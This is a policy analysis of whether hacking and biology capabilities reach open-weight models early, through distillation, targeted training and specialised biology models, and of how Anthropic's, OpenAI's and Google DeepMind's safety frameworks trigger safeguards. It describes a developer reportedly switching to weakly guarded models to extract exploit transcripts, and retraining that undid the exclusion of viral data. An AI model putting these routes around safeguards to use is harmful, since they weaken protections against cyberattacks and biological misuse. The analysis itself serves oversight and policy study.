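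### Whether a copier can single out hacking

The main reason to expect distillation to spread a narrow skill early is that the developer copying a model chooses which questions to ask it. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai did this before releasing GLM-5.3. Z.ai's researchers reportedly turned public records of vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag challenges, had another American company's top model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results.

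Hacking suits distillation because a program can check whether a solution works. If the teacher succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the copier can train the student on only the successful transcript.

The obstacle is getting the transcripts. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried Fable, whose cyber safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to the other two models specifically because it considered their safeguards weaker. Distillation can therefore transfer hacking skills only up to the level of the strongest poorly guarded model. Restricting access altogether is a stronger barrier, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

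GLM-5.3's scores suggest that copying was only part of how it learned to write exploits. In CAISI's tests, it scored well above both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, even though CAISI had switched off those two models' system-level safeguards. The agencies say Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. If GPT-5.5 was the unnamed teacher, GLM-5.3 clearly surpassed it. Keeping only the successful transcripts could explain some of that lead, but Z.ai's own reinforcement learning probably explains much of it. If the teacher was a newer and stronger model, imitation could explain more of GLM-5.3's skill.

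GLM-5.3 also built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, with no known copying of Mythos Preview's outputs. Preventing others from copying a model evidently doesn't stop a trailing developer from reaching a similar level by other means.

It is unclear whether Kimi K3 is weak at exploits because Moonshot copied from Fable, which has cyber filters. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5, but Fable had been public for only about five weeks when K3 came out. Anthropic describes a ten-day period in which Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude, nearly all to Opus models. If Moonshot copied mainly from Opus, Fable's filters explain little of the weakness. K3 was also weak in mathematics, even though the agencies list it among the skills Moonshot copied.

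According to the White House memorandum, distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skill of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Both could be right about different skills, because a developer can copy a stronger model broadly and then train its own model to surpass it in one field.

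### Experiments on which skills carry over

Experiments on hacking skill have had mixed results. Training on a stronger model's solutions barely raised the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss, while Zhuo and colleagues improved a weaker model much more with only 486 examples. The models, tests and data all differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to one cause. It is consistent with the view that imitation helps most when the student model lacks basic skills, and less when it already has them but wastes its attempts.

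Comparing how well different skills copy would require the same student, the same teacher and equal amounts of data on each skill. Epoch AI's analysis of the students distilled from R1 comes closer to this, though it covers harmless skills. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only by a factor of a few on GPQA Diamond. Mathematics depends more on method and GPQA more on knowledge, which gives weak grounds for guessing that exploit development, which is largely method, would copy better than specialist biology. The grounds are weak because the analogy rests on only two benchmarks and the MATH figure may be partly due to an easy test.

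Anthropic makes the broader claim, based on its own research, that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either subject. The company gives no figures, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it sells the models being copied and campaigns for tighter chip controls. Still, the claim is plausible, since better reasoning helps with most tasks.

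If a student model becomes a better hacker because copying a stronger model's outputs teaches it to reason better, filtering out hazardous requests offers less protection than it appears to. But this would not make hazardous skills spread early, because the student should improve at other things too, and its lag in hacking would stay close to its general lag. Early spread requires the targeted kind of copying that Anthropic attributes to Z.ai, or targeted training by the follower itself.

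### What distillation saves and what chips limit

Epoch AI asked in April whether followers could make up for having about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considered three ways to compensate: inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods, and distilling their models. It found distillation the most promising because it helps followers much more than leaders.

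Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times across a broad range of skills, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it. The evidence is indirect. The open-weight model Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers used other improvements as well. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than the models they came from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI calls its conclusion a weak guess, which seems fair.

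The amount of data needed is not much of an obstacle to distillation. Distilling R1 took about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or four billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from ten million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says that over ten days in June, Z.ai ran 770,609 exchanges through its system for extracting and cleaning Claude's reasoning, nearly as many as the examples used to distill R1.

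Epoch AI adds that a developer who cares only about a few narrow capabilities can save much more. This claim is the strongest general argument that distillation could spread a hazardous skill early, but Epoch AI infers it from results like those on MATH and did not test hacking or biology.

Instead of copying, followers can do more reinforcement learning of their own, but that takes chips. Each attempt at a long task uses computing power, and so do the experiments to find out which methods work. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Anthropic argues that limited compute is what holds Chinese laboratories back, and that distillation and loopholes in export controls have kept them close. It also points out that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

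Chip limits probably slow general progress more than progress in one chosen skill. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months without changing the base model, and a follower short of chips can still spend them on security tasks. If so, tighter limits could lengthen a follower's overall lag while leaving its lag in hacking about the same, and its hacking skill would arrive early relative to its general ability. This is an inference from one company's choices, and leading developers might extend their lead in hacking too.

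Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a test of how much it matters. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026) reports early evidence that they cut the data copiers collect from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, who are paying customers. If the followers relied mainly on copied data, their next models should fall further behind, starting with the skills they had copied most.

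The test will be imperfect because copiers have other sources of training data. They can use other companies' models, as Z.ai reportedly did when Fable's safeguards hindered it, or pay people to write training examples, which the Zyphra developer considers feasible in China but slower and more expensive. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only 11 days after Anthropic's announcement, too soon to learn much about the effect from its scores.

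## Specialised biology models and biological knowledge in chatbots

Biology allows a second test of whether dangerous skills spread early, but it involves two different kinds of model. General chatbots may contain enough biological knowledge to help someone with laboratory work, and an analyst can compare their lag in biology with their overall lag, as with hacking. Specialised models trained on proteins or genomes have no general ability, so they have no overall lag to compare.

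### How far open chatbots trail in biology

Developers often use the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that the answers are not supposed to be available online, and that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms. In April 2026, SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. The rival models SecureBio names in its findings are all closed, so the result shows how well frontier models performed but not how far open-weight models lagged behind them.

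Refusals make lags in biology especially hard to measure. On SecureBio's test of molecular biology methods, Claude Opus 4, which was already available in June 2025, was the only model to beat GPT-5.5. But it refused more than half of the questions and scored higher only on those it answered. The frontier therefore advanced with GPT-5.5 if refusals count as wrong answers, but had not moved in ten months if they are ignored, though the questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier. Refusals are also hard to identify, because GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution.

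The safety nonprofit SaferAI found the open model GLM-5.2 a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both legitimate and harmful uses. CAISI had put the model's overall lag at 6.1 months. If "a few months" means three to six, GLM-5.2's lag in biology was about zero to three months shorter than its overall lag. That range is too wide to establish that biology skill spread earlier than general capability. CAISI's results can't narrow it, because its test of sensitive biological questions did not check whether the answers were correct.

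An older model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, allows a better comparison. It came out just under four months after o4-mini and roughly matched it both in biology and overall, so its biology lag and its overall lag were about equal.

More recent tests cover ordinary biological research. *BioStudyBench* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce findings from biomedical studies published after the models' training data ended. Each model attempted 25 tasks three times, both from prior knowledge alone and with data and analysis tools.

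| Model | Weights | Prior knowledge only (%) | With data and tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 50.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 40.0 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 46.7 | 93.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 26.7 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 25.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 24.0 | 74.7 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | Open | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 24.0 | 56.0 |

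With data and tools, GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-6 Astra by about 250 points on CAISI's ability scale. It trailed the best closed model by 50 points or less on most of the general tests in Z.ai's comparison. This is weak evidence that biology skill arrived late, because the closed models in the table are newer than the ones Z.ai used, and a 250-point gap here amounts to three or four tasks out of 25. Calculating a lag would also require scores for older closed models, which the table does not include.

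*BioAgent Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. The best open-weight models often built workable analyses, but their results varied more than those of closed models, and they failed more often to produce the final file. None of these results clearly shows a biology lag outside the four to seven months that AISI found for hacking.

### Whether high scores mean real help

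A chatbot that outscores virologists on a written test may still be little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first received four hours of training in using chatbots.

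Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that used a harmless stand-in to model the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and the supply list included irrelevant materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

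Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance. The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the chatbot group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among people who attended nearly every session, that difference was significant (79.7% versus 62.5%).

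Chatbot users also tended to get further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of chatbot users succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

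The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success at the actual completion rates, about nine or ten chatbot users would have finished instead of about five, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

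Several things seem to have limited the chatbots' usefulness. They often gave wrong answers on the DNA-assembly task, and 40% of those with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. Heavier users were no more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching.

An earlier Anthropic study, cited by Bengio and colleagues, suggests a larger effect. In that study, models without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. The two results could both be right if chatbots help more with planning than with laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that would welcome a reassuring result, helped fund the laboratory trial, but blinded assessment and preregistration of the main comparison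 left little room for bias.

The trial's result is a fair guide to what a novice could do with an open-weight model equal to the mid-2025 frontier, because the organisers had switched off the safety filters and the chatbot group was therefore working much as users of an open-weight model would. Today's open-weight models are stronger than the chatbots in the trial. Participants got most of their help from models older than GPT-5, which was available to them only for about the last two weeks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 is roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out almost four months after the trial ended.

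In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. The trial didn't include trained biologists. Three SecureBio experts who spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 concluded that its reluctance to give practical details probably limits how much it helps novices, but that it could still help experienced people plan.

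### Models that know only biology

Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, learned patterns in DNA, and ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned patterns in proteins. Biologists use such models to predict the effects of mutations or to propose new designs. Neither model can answer an ordinary question in English, so a regulator who ranks models by general ability would miss them.

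Specialised biology models also take much less computing power to train than leading chatbots. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per letter. EvolutionaryScale reported about 10^24 FLOP for its largest ESM3 model. The largest general models of 2025 used more than 10^26 FLOP, at least 40 times as much as Evo 2.

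Release terms for specialised biology models vary. Arc published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. At ESM3's launch, EvolutionaryScale published the weights of only a small version, for non-commercial use, and kept the larger ones on its own service. Google DeepMind restricts its protein-design model AlphaProteo to selected researchers. When academics publish the best model of its kind as soon as it is ready, open models do not lag behind restricted ones in that skill, so defenders have no time to prepare before it becomes openly available.

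Bengio and colleagues report two surveys of biological AI tools. Webster and colleagues (2025) rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools were both. The rating took ease of access into account, so it is unsurprising that many of the high-rated tools are open. The other survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

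Training compute is a poor guide to ability even among specialised models. *ViroBench* (2026) compared 66 genome models on tasks involving viruses and found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than the number of parameters. A small model built on that finding outperformed much larger ones by 67.5%.

These models' designs often fail in the laboratory, so someone still has to test them. Researchers have used one genome model to design a substantially modified virus, but it infects bacteria, not people.

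A chatbot can make specialised tools easier to use. SecureBio tests this with nine tasks from a protein-design project, in which the chatbot must plan the work, choose tools and run some of them. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models when it cooperated, but it refused most of the tasks at high rates. Someone using an open-weight chatbot that doesn't refuse would avoid this obstacle. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little research on how much such help adds to the risk, particularly when the user is a novice.

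### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers can't train a genome model to turn down malicious requests as they can a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, explains that these models cannot recognise a user's intent, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model. One option is to leave hazardous data out of the training set. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

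Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether that protection would survive further training. They trained a smaller version of Evo 2 on publicly available data of the kind that had been excluded, then tested it on viruses they had held back. With very little computing power, the model learned to model close relatives of the viruses in the new data about as well as it modelled harmless DNA from its original training. More distant relatives were much harder to model, and longer training produced a modest improvement in one case and no significant improvement in another.

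The extra training also improved the model's predictions about mutations. Their average correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was close to the result for ESM 2, an older protein model whose developers had not excluded such viruses from its training data. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 had contained much of this information before the extra training. A simple statistical method applied to the original model's internal representations did about as well as the retrained model.

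A correlation of 0.16 is still weak, since it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities are too limited to be readily exploited for harm. They tested only one model, and did not test whether it could design viral proteins. Their experiment is good evidence that excluding data did not keep Evo 2's abilities well below those of an unfiltered model, but it does not show that Evo 2 is dangerous. They note that the effects of filtering have sometimes survived further training better in language models. However, filtering had no clear effect on gpt-oss's biology scores.

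### Controlling access to the data

Wei and colleagues could restore some of what Evo 2's developers had left out because those data were public. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) propose controlling pathogen data, which they sort into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" by how much each type is expected to contribute to a model's hazardous abilities. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now so widely available that data may be one of the best remaining points of control. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

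*ViroBench* supports their reasoning, because a developer can't make up for a lack of varied data just by building a larger model. The results from Evo 2 suggest that controls would have to cover groups of related viruses, since a model can learn about one virus from its close relatives.

Nobody can withdraw data that laboratories around the world have already copied. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose separate controls for newly created data. Their benefit depends on whether the most hazardous abilities require data that nobody has collected yet. If existing public data are enough, the controls would mostly burden scientists, who use the same kinds of data to develop vaccines and track outbreaks.

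*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends combining data controls with other measures, such as limiting who can download a model's weights and monitoring how people use it. For chatbots, SecureBio's *BioTIER* (2026) uses 542 prompts to separate knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe from the much larger body of biology that science needs. It is meant to help developers decide what to exclude from training and what a model should refuse. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen orders, whichever model a customer used.

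### Why biology may not follow the pattern in hacking

Automatic grading drove GLM-5.3's gains in hacking, but it is rarely available for laboratory work. OpenAI contrasts biology with mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers can check ideas without physical experiments. A chatbot's practical laboratory skill is therefore less likely to jump ahead of its other skills.

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer, and a follower could train on it in much the same way as on hacking. *BioStudyBench*, for example, checks answers against published results. This grading is less reliable than running an exploit to see whether it works, because a model can reach the published answer without deriving it properly, and the published answer may itself be wrong.

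Laboratory work also delays any harm after a capable model becomes available. An attacker with a coding model can retry a failed exploit within minutes, while a failed experiment can waste days and scarce materials. Only nine of the 153 novices finished the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided. This delay doesn't change the lag between open and closed models, but it gives defenders more time after an open release. They may need that time because developing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a software flaw.

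Automation could shorten the delay. GPT-5.5 did well on a SecureBio test that involves writing code for a liquid-handling robot.

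## Company safety frameworks: which capability sets off which safeguard

Several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, also called scaling policies, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. Most of their thresholds are based on a specific skill rather than a model's overall rank, so they can apply to a middling model with one dangerous skill. However, overall capability often determines which models a developer tests and when.

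### The skills behind the thresholds

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as current on 2 December. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds of weapon and one for new kinds that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

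| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters requests and answers, vets users who need exemptions, keeps testing for jailbreaks, protects the weights |
| Anthropic, new biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Applies protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
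| Anthropic, hacking | No threshold | No safeguard specified |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Secures the weights and adds safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
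| OpenAI, hacking, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

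The changelog for Anthropic's scaling policy records no removal of a hacking threshold since the company rewrote the policy in February, so its decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April apparently fell outside its own list of thresholds. Anthropic instead controls hacking through its usage policy and product safeguards, and *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends both to new ways of breaking widely used encryption. These controls let the company respond quickly to a new skill, but it could also loosen them more easily, because the scaling policy's requirements for board approval and a public changelog don't apply to them.

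OpenAI and Anthropic both measure biological help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's new release doesn't change either baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking is less clear because it refers to removing "existing bottlenecks". If GLM-5.3 has already removed a bottleneck, an equally capable OpenAI model arguably removes nothing. OpenAI probably didn't intend this reading, since its criteria for which skills to track also mention the tools of 2021.

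The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking vague and points out that AI could make human hackers much more capable before it automates their work. A model that helps a criminal with every stage of an attack but automates none of them might stay below High.

Google DeepMind also sets thresholds by capability. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the hacking level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. It reaches the weapons level if it helps groups with low to medium resources cause similar harm. The company pairs these levels with security for the model's weights and limits on deployment, and runs tests meant to detect when a model is approaching a level.

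In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 that assesses hacking and biological threats separately. It calls for stronger safeguards when a model crosses a "yellow line" and for suspending development or deployment when it crosses a "red line". The framework is a proposal to developers in general and doesn't bind Z.ai or Moonshot.

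### Which models a company tests, and when

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. In principle, this covers a small model trained only for hacking. But two of OpenAI's four examples depend on general capability. These are every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier. The other two are major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, and updated or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

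A footnote narrows that last example. If OpenAI fine-tunes or distils a model from one it judged below High, the new model will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. But a developer may have to test the model to find out whether its capability has risen.

If Z.ai had adopted this rule and judged GLM-5.2 to be below High, it would still have had a reason to test GLM-5.3, because it had deliberately trained that model to find vulnerabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been easier to miss, because its exploit skill rose well above K3's even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. Moonshot did test the model's exploit skill, but a developer who trusted the removal and saw only a modest gain in coding might have found no reason to test.

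Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its publicly released models, so a specialised model would eventually be reviewed. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. The policy doesn't tie this phrase to any particular skill. If it refers to overall capability, a small model that was exceptional only at biology would not require a separate analysis.

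Each risk report covers models up to a cut-off date that can be 30 days before publication. If such a model were released the day after the cut-off, it might not appear in a report for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes system cards with test results for individual models, so the delay would affect the full risk analysis more than the testing. The gap in coverage is wider for models that Anthropic uses only internally. The policy requires reports to cover these models if they pose much greater risks of misalignment or automated research, but exceptional skill at biology or hacking would not trigger this requirement.

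An older version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, explicitly made general progress the trigger for comprehensive assessments. Anthropic scheduled them after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute reflects both the amount of training computation and how efficiently it is used, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase.

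Such a trigger can miss a jump like GLM-5.3's. Z.ai more than doubled the previous model's ExploitBench score in under two months, well short of six months. It reused the same base model, so total training computation is unlikely to have increased fourfold. A developer that estimated effective compute from hacking scores would have noticed the jump, but one that estimated it from training resources could have missed it.

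OpenAI's newer rules mix general and specific triggers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires extra monitoring when models "of Sol capability or higher" use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The threshold refers to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a weaker model with one strong skill could fall outside the rule. But OpenAI also applies its strictest security controls to all cyber-related work, whichever model is involved.

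Some of OpenAI's other rules depend on general measures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, has nearly the same skill levels as the *Preparedness Framework*. But it covers only models that meet the laws' definitions, which depend on training computation. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to judge industry-wide thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would probably differ little between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because they share a base model and the later training rewarded success at tasks rather than better prediction of text.

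Developers use general triggers partly to reduce testing effort, but the reduction is small for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute spent less than $700 running ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, so a developer could afford a similar test of every model it planned to publish, whatever the model's overall score. General triggers make more sense in biology. Written tests are cheap there too, but a laboratory trial with human participants takes months, and no company could run one for every update.

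### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking skill in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated the hacking skill of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, which was specifically about hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that score could not show how far its skill extended beyond the test, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public between June and August. While working on them, Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

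Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

When tests are saturated, it is useful for a company to apply safeguards if it can't rule out a capability. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it already does this, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had. The approach also requires care with low scores. The Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3 gave a score near zero because of the software settings used, and a score like that can't rule out a capability.

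OpenAI's framework calls for the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. It had separately paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

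Whether OpenAI kept to its rule depends on when it specified the safeguards, which OpenAI itself decides. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against the 2025 definition. It was therefore still working out what Critical safeguards should be while deciding whether Astra's were good enough.

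OpenAI still put substantial safeguards on Astra. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions. It acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

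### Anthropic's decisions on biology and automated research

Anthropic has separate biology thresholds for known and new weapons. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons. In November, it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for new weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

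Anthropic did not automatically move a newer model up a level, which it might have done if it had gone by overall capability. Anthropic's finding is harder to check than OpenAI's on Astra, because a working exploit is direct evidence of hacking skill, while nobody can safely test whether a model would help a team build a new biological weapon.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the main one not tied to a named skill. The company can meet it if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, plausibly because of automation. On 10 November, Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met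 it. The two judgements are compatible because the first concerns the company's pace and the second concerns a single model. A developer behind the frontier could acquire a dangerous hacking skill without coming near this threshold.

### When a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards

OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model "without instituting comparable safeguards". Before doing so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

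GLM-5.3 probably meets the opening condition. The High level includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which GLM-5.3 did against Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. It probably does not reach Critical, since it failed against Chrome. Confirming the lack of safeguards is easier than for a closed model, because anyone can test the published weights, as Irregular did.

The requirement to be more protective than Z.ai is then very easy to meet. Nobody monitors copies of GLM-5.3 on private machines, so even a weak filter on a closed model would be enough. The condition on overall risk is much stricter. OpenAI could argue that removing the filters from a model no better than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits would give attackers almost nothing new. That argument would be hard to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was far ahead of GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym, and even harder for Astra.

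The clause also treats cybersecurity as a single capability area, even though GLM-5.3 matched frontier models on tests of finding flaws and was well behind on most tests of exploiting them. A careful company would loosen its limits on finding flaws and keep those on building exploits. OpenAI's conditions might lead it to make that distinction but don't require it. OpenAI didn't cite the clause when explaining the Astra decision, and it was strengthening its safeguards in the weeks when Z.ai announced and released GLM-5.3.

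Anthropic has no equivalent clause for individual safeguards. It plans to keep its protections against known biological weapons whatever its rivals do. But it may justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that its own contribution to risk is small, given the models other developers have released. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument is a major factor, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve. GLM-5.3 changes little about how these rules apply to hacking, because Anthropic has no hacking threshold to relax.

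Competitors have more effect on Anthropic's promises to delay developing models that cross its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when even one competitor is close behind with weak safeguards. GLM-5.3 is not known to be capable of automating research, but a future follower with that capability could release Anthropic from both promises.

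Anthropic can still delay a release when the policy doesn't require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

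Anthropic's main argument for taking rivals into account is that one company can't control the total risk. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Restrictions also hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in, and they do little good if an attacker can download an equally capable model.

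Writing the exception down may also be more honest than leaving it out. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Publishing a condition at least lets outsiders ask whether the company has met it, while a company without one could rewrite its policy whenever a commitment became burdensome.

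The case against such commitments is that companies may weaken them just when they are most needed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 replaced that promise in February 2026. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The ratchet objection to marginal risk also applies, since a company that relaxes its commitments can give the next company a reason to do the same. Each company also judges its own case and has a commercial interest in the answer.

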